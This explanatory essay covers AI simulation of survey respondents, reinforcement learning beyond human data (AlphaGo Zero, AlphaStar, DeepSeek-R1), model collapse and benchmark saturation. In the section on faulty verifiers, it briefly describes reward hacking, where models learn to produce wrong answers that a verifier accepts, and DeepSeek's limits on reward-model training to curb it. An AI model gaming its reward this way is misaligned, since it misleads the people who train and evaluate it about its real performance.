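No simulation matched participants' answers better than their own retest did. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) cites the earlier result that interview-based simulations reached 85% of participants' own consistency. On the same scale, giving everyone the sample's most common answer to each question would score 75% (59.3/79.5), so a score of 85% is not 85% of the way to perfection. A simulation could also score above 100%, which only means matching people's answers as often as they match their own, 79.5% of the time. If all the questions had two options and people were equally steady on each, they would give their usual answer 88%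 of the time, and a model that knew the usual answers would match 88%. If people were completely certain on some questions and answered the rest at random, the maximum would be 79.5%. The true limit for such questions is somewhere in between, so the simulations have at least a little room left and possibly a lot.

Correlations lead to the same conclusion. On questions with ordered answers, people's retest correlation was 0.76, which gives a noise ceiling of about 0.87. Claude Opus 5.5's best-informed simulations reached 0.64, which happens to equal the retest correlation in the example above. Correcting for noise raises this to 0.74, so most of the gap between the simulations and a perfect match comes from errors in simulating the person, not from noise in people's answers.

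The simulations were much more consistent than the people, however. When run twice, they gave the same survey answer about 95% of the time, compared with 80% for the people. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) found that in personality tests, language models' answers to questions measuring the same trait agree with each other more than people's do. Models also exaggerate the relationships between different traits, but most of this exaggeration disappeared once the researchers corrected the human data for noise. On this account, the models describe people as they would look without lapses of attention.

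*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the correction relies on an estimate of how noisy each scale is, and that this estimate is unstable for scales with only two questions. If it overstates the noise in people's answers, the corrected human correlations come out too high and the models' exaggeration looks smaller than it is.

Park and colleagues' data also suggest that noise explains only part of the difference between the simulations and the people. The average strength of the relationship between two survey answers was 0.12 among the people and 0.21 in the best-informed simulations. Correcting for noise by dividing 0.12 by the retest correlation of 0.76 would raise it to only about 0.16. The simulations also exaggerated the effects of five psychology experiments, by a median factor of 4.9. Removing noise reduces the spread of answers within each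 group, which makes differences between groups look larger relative to that spread. But the smaller spread accounted for only a little over a third of the exaggeration.

Several newer studies suggest that models are better at describing groups than individuals. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), models' predictions correlated at 0.774 with the average human answer to each of 133 questions but did not reliably capture how individuals differed from the average. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) reports that a model matched people's answers 76% of the time, while people matched their own earlier answers 82% of the time when retested. Questions that people answered inconsistently also tended to be harder for the model. In *LLMs as survey respondents*, Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026) found that models usually beat a simple method that copies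 the person's answer to the most similarly worded question, but in one of the two transport surveys tested, they did no better than this method when few of the person's answers were available. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* describes a system that can run on a laptop and got the direction of differences between groups right 84% of the time, against 77% for a statistical model using demographics.

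### Why the gain is finite

Suppose many people estimate the length of a river. Each estimate is off by about 20% at random, but everyone learned from the same atlas, which overstates the length by 5%. The typical error of an average of *n* estimates, in percent, is

√(5² + 20²/*n*)

One estimate is typically off by 20.6%, the average of four by 11.2%, the average of a hundred by 5.4%, and the average of ten thousand by 5.0%. Adding more people cannot bring the error below the 5% that everyone shares. The random part of the squared error halves each time the number of people doubles, so the squared error approaches its limit as a power law.

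Lowering the temperature has a similar limit, since it can't go below 0. Voting improves each model only once, and after that, more training data only makes the vote count more accurate. A bigger copy of Maia 1100 would more accurately match the most common choices of 1100-rated players, including the traps that most of them fall into.

Averaging several models doesn't solve the problem, because models tend to make the same mistakes. On the neuroscience test, Luo and colleagues found that item difficulty correlated at 0.75 between models but at only 0.15 between models and people. A model and a human expert would therefore correct each other's errors better than two models would. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, the models' personality profiles were likewise about six times closer to each other than to people's.

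In Park and colleagues' economic games, the simulations chose the money-maximising option more often than people did. Adding interviews and survey answers did not change this. Simulating a thousand players with the same bias would give a very precise but wrong estimate of how people behave.

Averaging cannot correct a mistake that everyone in the training data makes, but combining facts from different documents sometimes can, because the mistake may conflict with something else in the data. If people in several cities had recorded how long boats took to travel the river, a model could in principle notice that the atlas was wrong. How far this can go depends on what the existing records imply, and the experiments so far involve puzzles much simpler than real research. Zhang and colleagues say that their chess results show only the removal of errors, and offer no evidence that a model can find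 solutions beyond a human expert.

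## Learning from results instead of examples

If everyone who wrote about the river had used the same faulty atlas, no way of averaging their estimates would expose the mistake, but measuring the river would. Reinforcement learning similarly uses results, by rewarding answers that turn out to be right, so the ceiling proof doesn't cover it.

### From lucky attempts to skill

A model makes many different attempts at a problem, and a verifier, such as a test suite or a proof checker, checks which ones are correct. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely, and the improved model repeats the process on more problems.

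If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose a model that copies human problem-solvers solves a problem 5% of the time. In fifty attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once. If training then taught the model to reproduce that success reliably, it would solve the problem every time, even though the people it copied solved it only one time in twenty.

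A model that succeeds on 0.01% of attempts has only a 0.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, and it would need about 25,600 attempts to raise that chance to 92%. A program that chose tokens at random would practically never produce a success to learn from. A model that imitates well is therefore a useful starting point even for a developer who wants to go beyond imitation.

Success on easier problems can also bring harder ones within reach. Suppose a proof needs two unusual steps and the model takes each of them 1% of the time. It takes both in 0.01% of attempts, so 50 attempts will almost certainly fail. On a problem that needs only one of the steps, 50 attempts have a 39% chance of success. If practice on such problems raises the chance of taking each step to 50%, a quarter of attempts at the two-step proof will succeed, and 50 attempts are practically certain to include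 a success.

### Go and StarCraft

Games provided the first dramatic demonstrations because their rules determine who won. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. One of its neural networks had first learned to predict human experts' moves. A year later DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) justified this approach in *AlphaGo Zero* by noting that human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable.

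In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues train a network that gives each move in a position a probability and estimates who will win. Before each move, the network guides a search through 1,600 simulated continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds and usually finds a better move than the network would pick alone. The network then trains to predict the moves that the search preferred and the winner of the finished game. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

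AlphaGo Zero learns to choose moves by minimising a cross-entropy loss, as language models do in pretraining. It therefore also learns by imitation, but it imitates a slightly stronger version of itself, and that version improves whenever AlphaGo Zero does.

AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. For comparison, the team trained a second network with the same design to predict expert moves. This network matched human moves more often than AlphaGo Zero's did but was the weaker player, and AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training.

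In a second run, a larger AlphaGo Zero network trained for 40 days on 29 million games. It reached a rating of 5,185 on a scale like the one used in chess. AlphaGo Master, which used the same method but with human data and hand-designed features, reached 4,858 and lost a match to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. During the first run, AlphaGo Zero had rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals play, then abandoned some of them for previously unknown variations. It was slow to learn ladders, a capturing pattern that human beginners learn early.

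AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because its opponent was always about as good as it was. One player wins even when both are equally bad, so half its attempts succeeded from the start. Without search, however, the fully trained network had an Elo rating of only 3,055, so the program's strength depended heavily on the time it spent examining each position.

StarCraft II, a strategy video game in which players command hundreds of units in real time, is harder to learn by trial and error. An agent chooses among roughly 10^26 possible actions at each step, and a game lasts thousands of steps. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them badly, it will lose more often, so it will learn to avoid aircraft before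 it learns to use them well.

DeepMind's agent for the game, AlphaStar, therefore began by imitating recorded human games. Imitation alone gave it an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of ranked players. It then trained for 44 days in a league of agents, some of which were there only to find weaknesses in the others. Training rewarded wins and penalised choices that differed too much from the imitator's. Its final ratings with the game's three playable races were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, above 99.8% of ranked players.

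In smaller StarCraft experiments, Vinyals and colleagues removed the human data to see how much it mattered. On a scale where a player that does nothing scores 0 and the game's "very easy" built-in opponent scores 418, an agent that learned without human data scored 149. An agent trained only by imitation scored 936, and one trained by reinforcement learning with every use of human data scored 1,540. Learning from results far outperformed imitation, but only when the agent imitated humans first.

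### Reasoning models

A pretrained language model is a much broader imitator than AlphaStar was after its first stage, and developers found that the same method works on it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is one of the most detailed published accounts. Models at the time commonly learned to reason from solutions written by people. DeepSeek argued that this limited their performance to the level of the examples, so it skipped that step and applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

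For each question in mathematics, programming or logic, the model wrote 16 answers at temperature 1. A program compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code against test cases. A right answer received a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, regardless of how the model had reached it. There was also a second reward for correct formatting, which is left out here. Training used each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in 16 is right, it gets an advantage of +3.87 and each wrong answer gets −0.26, so training shifts the model strongly towards the right answer and slightly away from the rest.

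The model learns nothing from a question if its 16 answers are all wrong or all right, because they all score the same. The most useful questions are therefore those it can solve only some of the time. With a success rate of 5%, 56% of groups of 16 contain at least one right answer. At 0.01%, fewer than two groups in a thousand do.

Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, about 5.3 million in total. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, the model's success rate rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%.

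As DeepSeek-R1-Zero became more skilled, its writing became less like a person's. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check its own work and try alternative methods, often with the word "wait". Its text also became harder to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single line of reasoning. For the successor model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for staying in one language, which made the text easier to follow but slightly lowered performance.

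### New strategies or old ones used more often

A model that improves this way may be learning new methods, or it may be relying more on good methods it already used occasionally. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) investigated this by comparing two open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They measured the share of problems each model solved in one attempt and in up to 1,024 attempts.

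After training, the models usually solved more problems on mathematics benchmarks in one attempt but fewer in 1,024. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle, both models solved more puzzles in 1,024 attempts after training, although one solved fewer in a single attempt. The other model's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% in one attempt and from 34% to 51% in 1,024. Before training, a 3.8% chance on every puzzle would have let this model solve practically all of them in 1,024 attempts, so its successes must have been concentrated on a minority of the puzzles, with a chance far below one in a thousand on most of the others. Training raised its chance on some of those others enough to solve them in 1,024 attempts.

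Cheng and colleagues explain both patterns with a simplified model in which an answer consists of a strategy and its execution. In this model, reinforcement learning keeps the strategies that worked most widely in training, in their original proportions, and discards the rest. Suppose a language model uses algebra 60% of the time, trial and error 35% and a clever substitution 5%, and only algebra and the substitution worked in training. Afterwards it uses algebra 92% of the time and the substitution 8%. New problems that only the substitution can solve become easier, but problems that only trial and error can solve become impossible, however many attempts the language model makes.

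The team also had a language model group each model's 16 answers to each of 240 questions by strategy. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the original had not used in any of its 16 answers to that question. On one programming question, the original model always compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used binary search, a much faster method.

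This doesn't prove that the strategies were new to the model. If a model uses a strategy in 2% of its answers, a sample of 16 answers will miss it 72% of the time. But a model can outdo its sources without inventing anything. If one writer in a thousand uses the best method, a model that copies those writers perfectly will use it in one answer in a thousand, while a model trained on results can learn to use it every time.

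### Proofs that nobody had written

Mathematics offers a cleaner test of whether models can go beyond their sources, because a problem that has been open for decades has no solution in the training data. One such problem is a 1979 conjecture by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 13-by-13 grid, each is a sum of more than six billion products. Computers can find the determinant quickly by using a shortcut. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, which mathematicians write as VP ≠ VNP.

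On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs by their models that VP ≠ VNP, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Both companies also released versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. In August *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, by the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, had listed a weaker result among a batch of problems that AI had just solved. It showed that computing the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* grid takes at least roughly *n*² log log *n* arithmetic operations, which left open a method using, say, *n*³. The new proofs ruled out *n*³ and every other fixed power of *n*.

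The day after the VP ≠ VNP proofs, OpenAI released nine more papers. In one, its model settled how fast computers can multiply large matrices, a question open since 1969. Doubling the size of the matrices multiplies the work by 8 with the schoolbook method and by 2^2.25, or about 4.8, with the best possible method.

It is hard to say how much of this ability came from reinforcement learning, because these systems combine it with pretraining and many attempts at each problem. Repeated attempts alone are a poor way to find a long proof. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP fills 70 pages, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Suppose such a proof takes 500 steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't correct itself would complete it about once in 140 billion attempts. At 99.9% per step, it would succeed in 61% of attempts. Checking the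 steps along the way would help in both cases, but the model must still be very reliable, or very good at repairing its mistakes, to produce a correct proof that a verifier can approve.

### Missing and faulty verifiers

A verifier's guarantee covers only what it checks. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in its formal files, as NDTV notes, but not that this statement matches the claims in the accompanying paper. OpenAI published both a paper and a Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In October 2026, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof is not the one in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But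 anyone who studies the paper to learn why the theorem is true may be reading an argument that no computer checked.

Other verifiers are less dependable than Lean, and their mistakes matter most on hard problems. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. If the model is right 5% of the time, 84% of the accepted answers are right. If it is right 0.01% of the time, only 1% of them are. Training on the accepted answers then teaches the model to produce more wrong answers that the verifier accepts, which researchers call reward hacking.

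DeepSeek used fixed rules to reward mathematics and programming because it had seen models exploit rewards that came from another neural network. Fixed rules can't judge whether a general reply is helpful, so for those replies the company trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that one of its language models had compared. It used this reward model only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of training, because longer training with it encouraged reward hacking. A reward model can overvalue superficial cues, as human judges do.

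Some questions can't be verified soon enough for a model to learn from the answer. In *Michael Nielsen*, his interview with the physicist, Patel gives the example of Aristarchus, who proposed in the third century BC that the Earth orbits the Sun. Athenians objected that the stars should then appear to shift over the year. Astronomers first measured the shift in 1838, so a training loop that waited for the result would have taken about 2,000 years per attempt. Patel also points out that scientists accepted the idea long before 1838, so people can recognise good theories without a decisive experiment. Nobody has turned that ability into a verifier as reliable as Lean. Silver and Sutton's proposal that agents learn from real experience would help where results arrive in hours or days, but not where they take decades.

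### How much one result can teach

In reinforcement learning, a model gets very little information from each attempt at a task, even when the verifier is perfect. The philosopher Toby Ord quantified this in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). For most of pretraining, a model gets about 3 bits of information from each token. In reinforcement learning on a task that either succeeds or fails, it gets at most one bit, at the end of each attempt. Ord estimated that attempts at reasoning problems ran to more than 10,000 tokens, and that the hardest software tasks needed perhaps a million. By these figures, a pretraining token provides between 30,000 and 3 million times as much information as a reinforcement learning token.

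A pass/fail result gives at most one bit of information on average, and only when the success rate is 50%. At 5%, an attempt yields 0.29 bits on average, and at 0.01% it yields 0.0015, because failure is expected. A good imitator therefore gets more information from each attempt, as well as more successes.

Ord tied this to where AI progress should slow. He expected pretrained models to climb easily towards the human range and then slow near its top because they learn from people, much as a country's growth slows once it has caught up with richer ones. Reinforcement learning could pass through the human range "without even a kink in the learning curve", as Go programs had done. But Ord suspected that, because it has so little information to learn from, it would improve only the skills developers chose to train, whereas pretraining had improved thousands of skills nobody had targeted.

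He also listed reasons to discount the comparison. The figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. A verifier can sometimes give partial credit. And one bit about whether a method works may be far more useful than several bits about the wording of a hasty web forum comment.

In a second essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord used OpenAI's published charts to estimate the returns to more computing power. Giving a model 100 times more computing power to think with raised its score on AIME problems from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times more.

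A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added little to the cost of training while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the total. Going from 1% of the pretraining budget to 10% raises the total by only about 9%. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times as much. The launch video for xAI's Grok 4 suggested that the company had reached that point by July 2025. Ord thought that other companies were close, and that perhaps one more tenfold increase would be affordable. Another improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need a million times more reinforcement learning, which would take five years of the world's electricity.

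The low information content alone can't explain these diminishing returns. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times more computing power than pretraining, its curve would sit further to the right on a logarithmic chart but be just as steep. For the curve to be flatter, the model has to learn less from each unit of computing power as training goes on. Longer attempts would have this effect, and DeepSeek's model did write longer answers as it improved, but this explains the observed slope only if the answers lengthened fast enough.

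Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes the estimate. Ord had read the slopes off a few points on charts from which OpenAI had removed the numbers on the horizontal axis. In separate, much smaller experiments, a newer algorithm had more than twice the slope of the one DeepSeek used. Epoch AI also points out that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling by roughly 5 to 10 times a year. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens with a model from April 2025 and about 5 million with one from that December. Because the later model's tokens were more expensive, the cost fell only by a factor of about 3 in those eight months.

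Later evidence partly supports each side. Cheng and colleagues used curves fitted to the early part of several training runs to predict the rest. The accuracy of the predictions depended on the training problems and the skill being measured, so a single rule like Ord's 10,000 is unlikely to hold everywhere. Training on mathematics reliably improved mathematics but had mixed effects elsewhere. Even when the two models were trained on the same problems, their scores on the same unrelated test often moved in opposite directions. This fits Ord's suspicion about breadth, although the models were small by 2026 standards and the training was short. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP came a year after Ord's essays, so the gains had not run out, but they came in a field with an almost perfect verifier, where his argument gives the least reason to expect trouble.

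### Copying one's own output without a check

Training on a model's own output is harmful if the output isn't checked. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that, as models write more of the web, training later models on this text indiscriminately causes irreversible defects, an effect known as model collapse.

Rare behaviors disappear first when models train on the output of earlier models. Suppose 1% of chess games begin with an unusual opening, and a model that copies the players perfectly generates 100 games to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of those games includes the opening. In that case, the successor will never play it, and neither will any model trained on the successor's games.

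Errors can also accumulate. Suppose a model estimates the length of a river from a batch of real measurements, with an expected squared error of 1. It then simulates an equally noisy batch, the next model learns from that batch, and so on. If each new batch replaces the last, every generation adds 1 to the expected squared error. If each new batch joins all the earlier ones, including the real one, generation *t* adds only 1/*t*², because the new batch is one of *t* in the pool. The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds 1.645. The table compares both cases with a pool of the same size in which every batch is real.

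| Generation | Each batch replaces the last | Batches accumulate | All batches are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

Researchers have found the same contrast in more realistic settings. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) concludes that accumulating data prevents collapse rather than just delaying it. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) adds that this holds even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. In the example, only 1% of the pool is real by generation 100. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) agrees that training only on synthetic data makes collapse inevitable and that real data mitigates it.

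*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this because it compares a mixture with the same amount of purely real data, as the last two columns of the table do. It reports that collapse generally persists in a mixture unless the synthetic share becomes vanishingly small. By that comparison, the accumulating model has an error of 1.63, where real measurements would have brought it down to 0.01. Most of the dispute is about whether "collapse" means an error that grows without limit or one that stays higher than it need be. Under either meaning, a model learns nothing new about the river from its own guesses.

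A verifier adds a fact that the model did not already have, such as whether an answer is correct. Without one, a model that trains on its own answers is training on simulated measurements. AlphaGo Zero trained on 29 million of its own games and kept improving because the rules of Go determined who had won each one. DeepSeek trained R1 partly on text that earlier versions had generated, but used rejection sampling, which means generating many answers and discarding those that fail a check.

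## Why test scores flatten even when ability does not

Most graphs of AI progress also depend on verifiers. Researchers write a fixed set of questions, called a benchmark, and a program checks each model's answers against a key. The share of right answers can't exceed 100%, so the graph must eventually flatten even if the models keep improving. Researchers call a benchmark saturated once the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer shows which is better.

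### How steady gains produce an S-curve

Psychologists who design exams have a formula that shows how this happens. The item-response model relates a test-taker's ability, θ, to the difficulty of a question, *b*. The chance of a right answer is

σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

where σ(*x*) is the logistic function, *e*^*x* / (1 + *e*^*x*). When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The number *a*, the question's discrimination, controls how sharply the chance rises around that point. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses the formula to place models that took different mathematics tests on a single scale. Only differences between ability and difficulty matter, so the scale needs a reference point. Epoch AI picks a question of medium difficulty and sets its *a* to 1 and its *b* to 0.

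Suppose a test consists entirely of questions like that one, and ability rises by the same amount every year. The score is 5% at an ability of −3, 27% at −1, 50% at 0, 73% at 1 and 95% at 3, so it follows an S-curve over time. Going from −1 to 1 adds 46 points, but going from 3 to 5 adds only 4, even though the model then makes about a seventh as many mistakes as it did at 3.

A score can also flatten in the middle. If half the questions have difficulty −3 and half have difficulty 3, abilities of −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5 give scores of 6%, 25%, 45%, 55%, 75% and 94%. Progress seems to stall around 50% because the models can answer most of the easy half and almost none of the hard half. If the easy half came from students and the hard half from experts, the gap in difficulty could look like a barrier at the human level.

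The formula does not prove that ability grows in a straight line. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims such as "AI is hitting a wall" need a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming, and that no measure of AI has this property. The item-response scale doesn't have it either. If we describe ability by φ = *e*^θ instead of θ, the chance of answering the reference question becomes φ/(φ + 1), and every prediction stays the same, but steady growth in θ is exponential growth in φ. Test results can therefore show that a model has improved, but not whether its ability grew linearly or exponentially.

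### Ceilings below 100%

On many tests, even a model that answered every question correctly would score below 100%, because some of the answers in the key are wrong. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems, which Epoch AI had commissioned with funding from OpenAI. The following month, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* put the share of FrontierMath problems with errors at 42%. In Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7.

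If all 19 of those problems had wrong answer keys, a flawless model would have scored 62%. Wrong keys are also hard to notice while models are weak, because the number of points lost grows with ability. A model able to solve 10% of the problems would have lost about 4 points, but one able to solve 90% would have lost 34.

Some scores measure agreement with human labels instead of correctness. Suppose doctors label scans as healthy or diseased and are right 90% of the time. A model that is also right 90% of the time, but makes its mistakes independently of the doctors, agrees with their labels 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Halving that model's errors would raise its score by 4 points, and a model that is always right would score only 90%. A model can score above 90% only by learning to repeat the doctors' mistakes.

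A third kind of score is how often people prefer a model's answer to a fixed opponent's. On the chess rating scale, a lead of 200 points gives a win rate of 76%, 400 points gives 91% and 800 points gives 99%. If a model gained 200 points a year, its win rate would nearly stop rising after three or four years.

Epoch AI rescales scores when it knows what guessing earns on a test and the highest score attainable. If guessing earns 25% and the highest attainable score is 85%, a raw score of 70% becomes (70 − 25)/(85 − 25), or 75%. This works only if somebody has worked out the true maximum, and FrontierMath had been in use for a year and a half before anyone corrected its answer keys.

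### Two exams that models outgrew

Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, each condensing a few weeks of research into one question with an answer that a program can check. Epoch AI once wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% fourteen months later.

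The table includes intermediate results from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The last column gives the log odds of a right answer, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is the inverse of the item-response formula. This value would equal a model's ability if every problem were as hard as the reference question.

| Model | Version of the test | Score | Log-odds |
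|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in July 2025 | original | about 5% | −2.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro | original | 13% | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | original | 38% | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | corrected | 83.0% | 1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | corrected | 90.2% | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | corrected | 97.6% | 3.7 |

The last two steps each add about 7 points to the score, but in log-odds the last step is more than twice as large as the one before it. The jump from 38% to 83% is hard to interpret because some of it probably came from repairing the test.

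The final figure is also much less certain than it looks. Tier 4 now has 43 problems, but two are public and don't count towards the score, so 97.6% means 40 right out of 41. One more mistake would have lowered the log-odds from 3.7 to 3.0, and one fewer would have made them infinite. A test this close to its maximum can show that a model is very good but not how good. Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated after GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no model had solved. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while this solution was quite close to Pantone's own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists two other saturated tests, with scores of 99.9% and 100%.

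OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, but the evidence suggests that this did not give its models an unfair advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had not shared.

Saturation also prompted the exam introduced in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts contributed 2,500 questions in over 100 subjects, competing for a $500,000 prize pool. Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the exam, reported that models at first answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which was allowed to use tools.

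This exam had faulty questions too. A later audit confirmed 668 questions, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The repairs alone raised the scores of eight leading models by 7 to 10 points on average. The exam's makers have since issued a refined set of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026, according to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Plotting that score on the same line as the older ones would suggest that progress had reversed, when only the questions and the model had changed.

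### Measures with no top mark

Ratings have no fixed maximum because the opponents can change. The chess rating formula is the item-response model with the opponent's rating in place of the question's difficulty, so the rating of a program that beats everyone can keep rising as long as stronger opponents appear. Epoch AI applies the same idea to tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164 in September 2026. The index has no maximum score, but it still needs some questions that the best models get wrong.

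Ratings based on human preference have no maximum score, but they can still flatten when users' questions are too easy to separate strong models. If two models both answer 90% of the questions perfectly, judges can only choose at random between those answers. Even if the better model wins all the remaining comparisons, its overall win rate is 55%, a lead of just 35 Elo points.

Counting solved open problems avoids answer keys, since a proof checker can confirm a solution that nobody knew. However, Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that companies announce their successes and not their failures, so the number of attempts is unknown. It is also usually unclear how much the attempts cost, how much mathematicians helped, and how much of a solution already existed in the literature.

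To get a proper success rate, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. They gave five AI systems $300 per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other systems solved none. The test therefore begins at the flat bottom of the S-curve, where four systems of different ability all score zero and a model could improve a great deal before its score rose.

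Cost is another open-ended scale. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI system and a person achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. The measure credits partial progress, but METR based the human cost on interviews with two contributors and a language model's estimates, and called the result very uncertain.

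### How time horizons work and where they fail

The time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of a task, which can increase without limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. AI models then attempt each task several times. As METR (2026) sets out, the chance that a model with horizon *h* completes a task that takes a person time *t* is

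σ(β(ln *h* − ln *t*))

This is the item-response model again, with the logarithm of the time a person needs as the difficulty. If β is 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds on 89% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. The horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model works, and the model is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

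Estimating where the fitted curve crosses 50% requires some failures. If a model solved every task, an infinite time horizon would fit its results as well as any other very long one. So when a model solves nearly every task in a suite, its ordinary score flattens, but its time horizon becomes very uncertain. The suite METR used until the autumn of 2026 had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a time horizon range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

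Small analysis choices have large effects on the estimated horizon. METR put Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, but excluding publicly available tasks lowered it to about 7, almost entirely because of five machine-learning tasks. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, which is better than the model actually did, the horizon fell to 9 hours. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve can cross 50% at a longer task length, which lengthens the estimated horizon.

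Human completion times are a second weak point. METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more in January 2026 but had timed people on only five of them. METR estimates that 80% of individual times are within a factor of three of the true length and 80% of expert guesses are within a factor of four. Replacing the guesses by timing two people on each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, even if everyone succeeded, and that total doubles whenever the tasks double in length.

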